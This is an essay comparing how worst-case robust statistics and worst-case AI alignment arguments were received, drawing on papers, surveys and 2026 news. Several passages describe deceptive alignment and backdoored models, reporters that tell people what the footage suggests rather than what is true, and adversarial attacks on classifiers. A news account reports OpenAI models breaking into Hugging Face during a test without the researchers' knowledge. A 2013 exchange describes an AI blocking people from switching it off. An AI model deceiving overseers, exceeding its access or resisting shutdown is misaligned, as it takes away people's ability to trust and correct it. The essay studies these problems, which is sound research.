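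Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's description of egregious misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange failure. He regarded it as the default result of optimising for almost anything, and thought the description would mislead newcomers. Christiano changed the wording and compared the failure to a malicious file that starts recording keystrokes when someone unzips it. Careless code can easily allow this, but good code should be able to prevent it. He still denied that misalignment was the default result of real attempts to build useful AI.

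Later in 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu turned the camera problem into a research challenge in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Its developers train a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter might learn to translate what the AI knows, or it might learn to predict what a person would conclude from the footage. These two kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever people understand what is happening, but different answers when the footage is misleading.

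Semi-verified learning works because trusted data can distinguish the candidates on a list. In the vault example, people can label only the cases they understand, and the two reporters agree on those cases. More of these labels wouldn't help choose between the reporters, however reliable the labels were.

### The high-stakes reliability experiment

Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at the non-profit AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, drew on another of Christiano's distinctions in an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He said Christiano divides alignment into the difficulties of judging an AI's actions and of avoiding catastrophes. If no single action can be catastrophic, good average performance is enough. Otherwise, developers need to prevent the worst failures.

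Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested Christiano's first approach on the second difficulty. One language model suggested continuations for pieces of fiction, and a classifier rejected any in which someone was hurt. The team used injuries in stories to stand in for catastrophes because people can easily recognise when a character is injured. Contractors then tried to write passages that the classifier would wrongly accept, sometimes with a tool that helped them find promising edits. The team retrained the classifier on the successful attacks.

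The researchers could set the classifier to reject even slightly suspicious text without noticeably reducing the quality of what remained. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. Performance on ordinary passages did not change.

This is an improvement against the attacks in the experiment, but it is far from a worst-case guarantee, because a person could still defeat the classifier in under an hour. The team later wrote that it had hoped to build a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. Reliability is also hard to establish by random testing. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a researcher needs about three million random tests without a failure, and the result applies only to inputs like those tested.

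### Backdoor defence as learning theory

ARC's 2024 work concerns a system that behaves differently on rare inputs. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) said that current alignment techniques optimise average performance well but don't give good worst-case guarantees. An AI that could tell whether it was in training might behave well only during training, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. ARC compares such an AI to a backdoored model.

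*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem as a game. The players know a class of functions that map every input to 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f from the class.
2. Chance selects one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
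4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and has to say which.

Here ε measures the change in later behaviour, not the share of corrupted training data. The defender can inspect the function it receives and try it on other inputs. The defender needs a specific input to judge because Goldwasser and co-authors showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect by examining the model alone.

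The trigger has to be chosen at random after f, because an attacker who knew it beforehand could leave the defender unable to tell the two functions apart. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 to exactly one input. The attacker could choose an f that answers 1 only to the trigger, then a second function that answers 1 only to some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a function that answers 1 to one input and would have to judge a different input.

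With unlimited computing power, the defender can succeed by voting. It labels a random sample of inputs using the function it received, predicts the output for the suspicious input from that sample, and repeats this many times. If most predictions differ from the function's output, it reports a backdoor. The samples must be small enough that most of them contain no altered inputs.

The defender's chance of success depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible pattern of answers. Suppose this is 100 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. Each sample then contains about 200,000 inputs, and fewer than a fifth of samples include an altered one. With enough votes, the defender is wrong in at most about 0.15% of games. In general, the chance of error is proportional to ε times the VC dimension, and no defender can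 improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The theorem guarantees little for large neural networks at realistic values of ε. Their VC dimension can exceed their number of parameters, so for a network with 13 billion parameters, the guarantee might cover only backdoors that affect far less than one input in 13 billion.

There is also a computational gap, as in robust statistics. The best general prediction method takes exponential time. If a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples, it also provides a fast defence. But Christiano and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker uses an obfuscator, which scrambles a program to conceal how it works without changing its behaviour. The original program's answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker reverses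 one answer and obfuscates the modified program, and no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input needs 20 or more questions less than 0.1% of the time. If a backdoor affects fewer than one input in two trillion, the input that triggers it must need at least 20 questions in either the original tree or the altered one. It is very unlikely to need that many in the original, so the defender can flag any input that takes 20 or more questions.

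The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that these results apply to AI systems only as far as the analogy holds. The random trigger is an obvious weak point, because a deceptive AI could wait for a sign that training was over, and that sign need not resemble a random draw from any distribution the defender has access to. But the attacker in the game can rewrite the model however it likes, while ordinary training may never produce anything so well hidden.

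### ARC's work on explanations

ARC's longer-term aim is to detect a change in how a model reaches its answers, even when the answers look normal. This approach is called mechanistic anomaly detection, and Mark Xu, who also worked on the 2024 paper, discussed it with Filan (2023). For example, if researchers could explain why an AI's plans usually lead to footage of a safe diamond, they could raise an alarm when the footage looked the same for a different reason.

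*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes ARC's approach as a combination of formal verification and research on the internal workings of neural networks. A complete proof about a large network may be impossible, so ARC studies estimates that improve with more arguments. *Research update* gives a simple example, estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no calculation, a reasonable estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Learning that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and learning that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. Once all 20 digits are known, the estimate is exact.

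One intended use is to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output that is too rare to appear in tests on random samples. Developers would need to formally define the catastrophe and the inputs.

In 2025, discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raised the problem that some facts have no mathematical explanation, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A defender of the agenda hoped that an explanation could take such facts for granted as much as the trained network does. Another participant in the debate conceded that no realistic application could avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about learns from real-world data.

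ARC has kept to this programme. In *Returning to ARC* (published no later than August 2026), its returning executive director announced a six-month push to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks and use them to detect and correct misalignment. The director called it an ambitious bet.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

A worst-case guarantee can cover possible training data, later inputs or trained systems. The filter must give an accurate estimate for every way of replacing a fraction ε of the training data. Redwood's classifier was supposed to give an acceptable answer for every later input. Christiano's training algorithm has to produce a safe system for every plausible way that training could turn out.

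| Work | What the adversary controls | Limit on the adversary | Success | How to check a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter | Part of the training data | At most a fraction ε of the points | An error of order ε√log(1/ε) for Gaussian data | Compare with the right answer on artificial data |
| *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* | The sequence of outcomes | Each penalty has a known maximum | Doing almost as well as the best adviser | Add up the penalties afterwards |
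| Amodei and colleagues | The learning system's own actions | What the system is able to do | Behaviour that matches the designer's intention | Experiment in simple environments |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Later inputs | What contractors can find | No accepted text contains an injury | Ask a person to read the text |
| Christiano and colleagues | The altered function | A random trigger and a share ε of altered answers | Detecting the trigger | Compare the two functions |
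| *My research methodology* | What the trained system turns out to be | The failure story must be plausible | Nobody can find such a story | Argue about the story |

A method that handles one kind of worst case may not handle another. A filter could remove every bad point from a training set without solving the problem of the two reporters, since both fit honest data perfectly. Conversely, a system that gave a safe answer to every possible input would be safe no matter how corrupt its training data was. Christiano's method covers the widest range of worst cases, because the unfavourable system may have learned from clean data and may behave well on every input that its developers try.

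The limits on the adversary also differ in how exactly they are defined. In robust statistics, the limit is a number, ε, and a user can argue about whether 10% is too high. In the backdoor game, the random trigger and the bound on altered answers are just as exact, though it is harder to say whether they describe a real AI. The requirement that a failure story be plausible has no exact definition. Two people who disagree about a story can add detail until one of them finds a contradiction, but this may not settle the disagreement.

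A developer can't tell from good behaviour alone whether an AI is deceptive, just as a statistician can't tell from a corrupted sample what fraction ε of it is corrupted. Developers can test their detection methods on models with planted backdoors, but these tests show only whether a method catches the kinds of deception that someone thought to plant.

Even if his search succeeded, Christiano expected at best convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story, not a proof of safety. He thought the experimental work needed after that would probably exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude.

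## Publication records, surveys and reviews: how the two were received

The evidence of how people received robust statistics differs from the evidence for alignment. Conferences accepted the papers on robust statistics, one of them hosted a tutorial, and a university press published a textbook. The evidence on alignment also includes opinion surveys, accounts of public meetings and a funder's unusually frank review. A programme committee judges whether a particular paper is correct and interesting, whereas researchers answering a survey report how much they worry about AI, and many of them may never have read a paper on alignment. Comparing the two kinds of evidence directly would make almost any subject in theoretical computer science look better received than alignment.

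### Conferences, a tutorial and a textbook

Theoretical computer scientists took up the new algorithms at once. Their leading general conferences, FOCS and STOC, published both 2016 breakthroughs and *Learning from Untrusted Data*. The big machine-learning conferences accepted the more practical papers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published the first thorough tests of the filter in 2017 and Sever in 2019, and NeurIPS published the certified defences in 2017 and spectral signatures in 2018.

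ICML also hosted a tutorial in 2020 to introduce the machine-learning community to the subject's core ideas and techniques, according to ICML's *Recent Advances in High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. The conference presumably considered the subject important, but four years after the breakthroughs, researchers outside theory apparently still needed an introduction to it.

Diakonikolas and Kane, who had both helped create high-dimensional robust statistics, published a textbook on it with Cambridge University Press in 2023. The book is good evidence that the field had matured and that a publisher expected people to study it, but weaker evidence of enthusiasm among outsiders.

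Statisticians have engaged with the work but have not accepted all of it. The 2026 review, for example, found Huber's model too pessimistic. There is little sign that companies training large language models use the filter on their data. Nobody seems to have surveyed machine-learning researchers on whether worst-case data corruption is an important problem. They might be no more sympathetic to concerns about data corruption than to worst-case arguments about AI.

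Some alignment research appeared at the same conferences. NeurIPS accepted Ziegler and colleagues' experiment on high-stakes reliability in 2022, even though the classifier fell well short of the near-perfect reliability they wanted. But NeurIPS accepts thousands of papers a year, so one acceptance is little evidence of wider approval. ITCS, a smaller theory conference, published *Resilience* in 2018 and the Alignment Research Center's paper on backdoor defence in 2025. The backdoor paper's acceptance suggests that theorists don't reject a theorem because it was motivated by worries about deceptive AI, though a referee can check the proofs without deciding whether a deceptive AI would resemble a backdoored model.

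Christiano's method of looking for failure stories and his problem of the two reporters are the clearest examples of worst-case alignment arguments in this history. He published both online, outside the conference system, so they have no record of acceptance or rejection to compare with the filter's.

### Objections in 2016

In the summer of 2016, researchers discussed the state of AI, its benefits and its risks at four White House symposia. Conn (2016) watched all four for the Future of Life Institute and wrote in *Transcript* that speakers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues and particularly wanted to avoid superintelligence. But many of the problems they raised when discussing their own research concerned control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought would matter for advanced systems too. She also recalled that Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, had compared worrying about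 long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Conn worked for an organisation that funded AI safety research, and she was arguing that long-term concerns deserved more attention. She did not count how many speakers took each side. Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, attended one of the symposia and agreed with her account, but he was on the same side of the debate.

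That October, Baum (2016) wrote that many people in AI had reacted poorly to the focus on superintelligence. He quoted Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, who had called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum's list of near-term problems included racial and gender bias, excessive violence by military robots, and injuries from surgical robots and self-driving cars. He argued that the two sides could cooperate, since preventing harmful side effects was an unsolved technical problem for both current and future systems.

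Ng objected to the time scale, and Crawford to the neglect of present harms. Neither objected to worst-case reasoning itself, which can also apply to immediate concerns, as when an engineer wants a guarantee that a self-driving car will never hit a pedestrian. The accounts from 2016 are therefore direct evidence of resistance to discussing long-term risk, but only indirect evidence of how worst-case alignment arguments were received.

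*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* got a friendlier reception that summer. In August, two months after it appeared, Conn called it well received when she introduced a conversation between Baum and Dario Amodei. Amodei said he had found the warnings of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought-provoking, but believed machine-learning researchers should, for the time being, stick to the kinds of system already being built. He had noticed that earlier work on unintended behaviour was scattered across largely unconnected parts of the literature, and he wanted to bring it together.

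His examples were ordinary product failures. A speech recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers could fail badly on other accents, and Google's photo software had classified people of colour as gorillas.

Two months is too soon to judge a paper's influence, but this one was still being cited in 2022. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022), which reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, cited it as one of three works that explain why somebody might expect AI to cause a catastrophe. So at least one group in mainstream AI research treated the paper as a standard reference. That does not fit the view that the field simply rejected alignment, although most of the paper's five problems don't depend on worst-case arguments.

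### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016, Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also advised Open Philanthropy on its review of MIRI, which assessed alignment research much less favourably.

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. In its main programme, Agent Foundations, it tried to work out from first principles how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. MIRI hoped that designers who understood this would make fewer disastrous mistakes. Open Philanthropy found the work hard to evaluate because it didn't belong to an established academic field and few people had the background to judge it.

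The funder therefore asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. This would help the funder judge what an additional researcher might contribute. It also reduced the risk of a conflict of interest, because Christiano might have collaborated on some of the older work.

MIRI sent five results. Four were about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that take too much computation to check. For example, nobody can compute the 10³⁰th digit of π, but a probability of one in ten that it is a 7 seems reasonable. One of the four was about online learning when feedback can be delayed indefinitely, which is close to the framework Steinhardt had used in his 2014 reply to Yudkowsky. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

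Two advisers reviewed each of the first four papers in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, on logical induction, so it presented the work in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their impressions.

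The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from advanced AI. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to find. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

Most reviewers, internal and external, thought the results were technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the paper on self-reasoning, whose outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could do such work. One unfinished draft received very mixed reviews. Summarizing its advisers' discussion, Open Philanthropy said the total output was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

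Open Philanthropy published these as collective judgements. It singled out Christiano as the adviser who had thought about such topics longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. It gave no separate verdict from Steinhardt, so the review shows that he helped assess the work but not that he personally rejected it.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, unenthusiastic reviews are little evidence that the research was poor, but an institute with weak results might have made the same prediction. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative way to measure progress.

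Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Instead it gave $500,000, "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It reasoned that its own assessment might be wrong, that the grant might bring more people into the field, and that MIRI had been among the first to explain the alignment problem in detail. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

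Open Philanthropy thought MIRI put an unusually high probability on catastrophic accidents and was pessimistic about making safety measures robust and general. It counted this outlook in MIRI's favour, because somebody ought to study how standard approaches could fail. But it had doubts about the relevance of a particular body of mathematics and the pace of progress on it. It also criticised MIRI's communication, which it believed had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI.

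The review is strong evidence that people who took AI risk seriously could be unconvinced by a prominent programme for reducing it. But about a dozen people assessed five technical results from one institute, so the review supports few conclusions about worst-case alignment arguments in general.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI, sooner than it had expected, with $3.75 million over three years. It did so mainly because a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding had reviewed the work on logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had also made several other safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

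On balance, the funder remained sceptical of MIRI's research after considering the advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The new grant was $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016. The size of a grant is therefore an unreliable measure of how far a funder agrees with the research it supports.

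### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported on the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2022 survey had 738 participants, all of whom had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML. The 2023 survey added four publication venues and had 2,778 participants. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, almost all the 2022 questions were identical to those asked in 2016, so opinion can be compared over time.

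AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

One group of questions was about a problem close to alignment. Respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than those other problems. Speakers at the 2016 symposia had likewise said that long-term concerns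 didn't need attention yet.

Michael and colleagues surveyed a narrower group between May and June 2022: people who had written at least two papers for the main computational linguistics conferences in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 who qualified, 327 (about 5%) completed the survey. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of members of the field's main professional association, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter.

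Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Several objected to the wording. Some would have agreed with a less extreme comparison, so Michael and colleagues think the figure understates serious concern about AI. Others said AI systems don't make decisions at all, since people choose the training data, the design and the uses.

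Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely to agree. Michael and colleagues suggest that this reflects the harm technology already does to these groups. If they are right, some respondents expected a catastrophe for reasons closer to Crawford's than to Yudkowsky's, and the total combines both kinds of respondent.

The survey also asked people to predict their colleagues' answers. Michael and colleagues wanted to detect mistaken beliefs about what others in the field think, since a researcher who wrongly thinks others look down on a subject may avoid it. They found large errors on other topics. For example, respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to believe scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did.

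The predictions were much more accurate for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). In the survey, 58% agreed that understanding it should be a significant priority for language researchers, and respondents had predicted a similar split. So by 2022 language researchers knew they were divided on the subject.

The table shows how much the apparent reception of AI risk depends on the question.

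| Source | Answers from | Question, abridged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Should society give AI safety research more priority? | 70% said yes |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | How important is the problem Russell describes? | 54% said very important or among the most important |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | 41–51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on wording |
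| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Are people's concerns about future AI risks due to misunderstandings of AI research? | 55% said almost entirely or to a large extent |
| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war? | 36% agreed |
| Portfolio | 2024 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | 51% gave at least a 10% chance |

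This table could support the claim that most AI researchers take the risk seriously, or the claim that most of them think the worriers are confused. Both are compatible with the answers, because a researcher can think the public misunderstands AI and still see a real danger. Portfolio also cites a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their concerns in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. People can consider a 10% chance of disaster credible when asked about it directly, yet name a different concern when unprompted.

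Low response rates add to the uncertainty. If researchers who see at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment were twice as likely as others to complete such a survey, a result of 51% would correspond to only 34% of everyone invited. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could observe, but those did not include the opinions of people who never replied.

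Grace and colleagues also report a 2019 survey by other researchers, in which 524 of 2,652 people (about 20%) took part. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from human-level AI at 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The difference is not large given how hard the question is, and in all four surveys the typical respondent considered a good outcome more likely than a catastrophic one.

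Critics have questioned the surveys' premise as well as their methods. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about the future draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Crawford made much the same objection in 2016. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to criticism of the methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She thought misunderstandings had led people to underrate their robustness, perhaps partly because the group had described them too briefly. She also noted that the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. This ranking shows that the public was interested in what AI researchers think, but not that the researchers agree.

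The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% by the summer of 2022, then to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Most of the recorded increase therefore came before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose later, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

None of the questions concerned worst-case alignment arguments directly. The surveys measure how many researchers think there is a serious problem, but not what kind of solution those researchers would accept. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction might reject worst-case arguments, believing that the standard is impossible to meet and that ordinary testing would reduce the risk more. Another who sees a 1% chance might accept them because the stakes are so high.

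### Public warnings in 2026

In September 2026, Insider.gr published a Greek account of a Bloomberg article on the AI debate. According to this account, people who predicted an AI catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, while attention went to AI's economic promise and risks. That changed after late July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

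In September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still worked on alignment there, publicly put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Christiano also said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

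Company leaders responded in ways that would have been surprising at the 2016 symposia. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told his staff he was open to slowing development. Amodei, by then the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly called for a slower pace and for independent evaluators to help assess models. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" had already appeared in July, and in September OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue.

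A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Requiring one before training continues puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Christiano's search for failure stories does. But a safety case usually only has to show that the risk is acceptably low, and it can rely on test results or estimated probabilities. A company could therefore accept safety cases without accepting worst-case alignment arguments.

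The public warnings also come from people who chose to speak. Many of them work at companies whose researchers AI Impacts' surveys probably undercount, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the surveys draw their sample. The fourth AI Impacts survey came out in the same month as Coxon's resignation, but its respondents had answered about 19 months before the Hugging Face incident. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

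Researchers' opinions may have changed less than the headlines. In early October 2026 the online publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, so that figure is compatible with no change since 2024. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

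## Explanations for the difference, tested against the record

Theorists accepted the 2016 algorithms quickly, but even some people who took AI risk seriously doubted worst-case arguments about alignment. At least six explanations are possible, and each has implications that can be checked against the historical record.

- Robust statistics limits its adversary, and alignment arguments often don't. If so, other research with a limited adversary should have escaped the charge of being unrealistic.
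- Robust statistics produces theorems that others can check and improve. Formal alignment theory should then have done better than informal argument.
- The 2016 papers answered an open question in an established field. New questions should then have struggled, whatever their subject.
- Alignment arguments concerned systems that did not yet exist. Doubts should then have faded as such systems appeared.
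- Tone, vocabulary and affiliation put researchers off. People who were comfortable with all three should then have found the arguments convincing.
- The two bodies of work had different audiences. The contrast should then shrink when the same people judge both.

### A limited adversary that critics still found unrealistic

Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model fail. In the best-known kind, the attacker changes each pixel of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model mistakes, say, a cat for guacamole. Researchers usually require the altered picture to stay within a distance ε of the original, so the attacker is limited as precisely as the adversary in robust statistics.

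Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defences had mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Well over fifty papers used roughly the same rules. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling example. Many papers mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but that attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers won't mind.

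The usual rules also give the attacker a randomly chosen picture to alter. If a model withstands every small change to 95% of pictures, an attacker who can choose among 100 unrelated pictures has a better than 99% chance of finding one that the model will get wrong after a small change. The standard score is therefore an average over ordinary inputs, even though it is based on the worst change to each one. Distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every pixel as much as possible, yet hardly anyone would see the difference.

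Gilmer and colleagues did not object to worst-case reasoning in general. They set aside the broader literature that treats learning and estimation as a contest with an adversary, including robust statistics, and said their criticism did not apply to some earlier security research, such as work on spam.

The limit in robust statistics is easier to defend because it restricts only how many data points the attacker controls. Someone who can plant only 3% of a set of film reviews can still write anything in those reviews. The rule that an attacker may make only small changes to a picture restricts the form of the attack, and a real attacker has little reason to follow it.

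So critics can call research unrealistic even when it sets an exact limit. Statisticians have called Huber's adversary too strong, while Gilmer and colleagues thought the rules for adversarial examples excluded the attacks people would really use.

Security is also just one reason to study the subject. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) listed three aims: general robustness, robustness against the worst possible attack, and robustness against practical attacks. The stop-sign objection applies mainly to the third.

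### Theorems, tests and the off switch

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, later presented the history of adversarial examples to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, from about 2024, he said researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress.

He found this surprising because such defences ought to be easy to test. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, and an attacker can use the same procedure on the input to increase them. But researchers often tested their own defences badly. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had together shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. Other papers reported that a model did better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. This should not happen,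 because the stronger attacker can copy the weaker one. The likely cause is an attack that got stuck before finding the worst input.

Carlini's example was a defence from a leading security conference. The test attack that came with it raised the model's accuracy, when an attack should lower it. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the search, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. Even the best defences had improved little since 2020.

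Carlini expected alignment to be harder. A researcher can define a correct label for a picture of a cat, but nobody has a formula that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Text is also made of separate words, so an attacker can't adjust it by tiny amounts as they can a picture. Carlini thought the smaller number of possible inputs might make language models easier to defend, but doubted that anyone could tell whether a defence had worked. He could judge a defence for images in two days, and believed nobody knew how to do the same for language models. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, makes the same case at greater length.

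He advised avoiding any alignment problem that includes adversarial examples as a special case, but he defended studying adversaries as a way to estimate the worst case. He argued that if someone who is trying to make a model misbehave can't do it, chance alone won't either. That is a good argument about accidents, but it is weaker for the systems Christiano worried about, which might search for harmful actions themselves and might be better at it than the human testers.

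This history suggests that researchers are attracted by a score they can try to improve, even without theorems. Steinhardt made a similar point in January 2014, in a conversation with Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. He said that "people tend to work on what they can evaluate", according to MIRI's published paraphrase (MIRI, 2014). He thought researchers would be especially interested in a good measure of progress on turning people's intuitive wishes into formal requirements.

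Alignment theory was not always well received, even when it included formal results. A theory conference accepted the Alignment Research Center's backdoor theorems, but most of the reviewers who assessed MIRI's mathematics in 2016 were unimpressed, and Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted its relevance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was better received than MIRI's results, though it contained no important theorem.

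In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky to argue about MIRI's strategy. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. They disagreed about how far MIRI had to develop a problem before others would work on it. Amodei thought a plain-English description would be enough, because academics are trained to formalise problems once they understand them. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve between half and 80% of a problem before anyone else would take it up.

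MIRI's summary of the disagreements (2014) puts Steinhardt on Amodei's side. But in the edited transcript (MIRI, 2014), Steinhardt tells Yudkowsky that the second method would attract more people, since whoever finished the work would get an easy paper.

MIRI already had one precisely stated problem to offer, the Löbian obstacle, which concerns whether a system that reasons by formal proof can trust a successor that uses the same axioms. Yudkowsky told the meeting that he valued the problem because other people could work on it, and that it might turn out not to be an obstacle to AI at all. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times but still thought he meant it was a minor obstacle. An outsider could easily have concluded that MIRI considered the problem crucial, and then dismissed MIRI's concerns on finding that it wasn't.

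Later in the meeting they tried to formalise something closer to the real concern. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that pursues a goal but has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt suggested a program that reads an input every thousand steps and halts if the input is 1. Yudkowsky replied that this described the machine the AI was running on, and that the AI would build another machine as soon as it could. Steinhardt then proposed an AI that achieves as much as possible while always obeying the signal to stop. Yudkowsky pointed out that such an AI would block anyone it saw reaching for the switch, so that the signal never arrived. Steinhardt agreed, but thought the full problem depended on several others that researchers should solve first.

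Each formal version was manageable because it left out what made the problem hard. Formalizing a problem in robust statistics leaves out less, because the distance between an estimate and the true mean is already a mathematical quantity.

### Old questions and new ones

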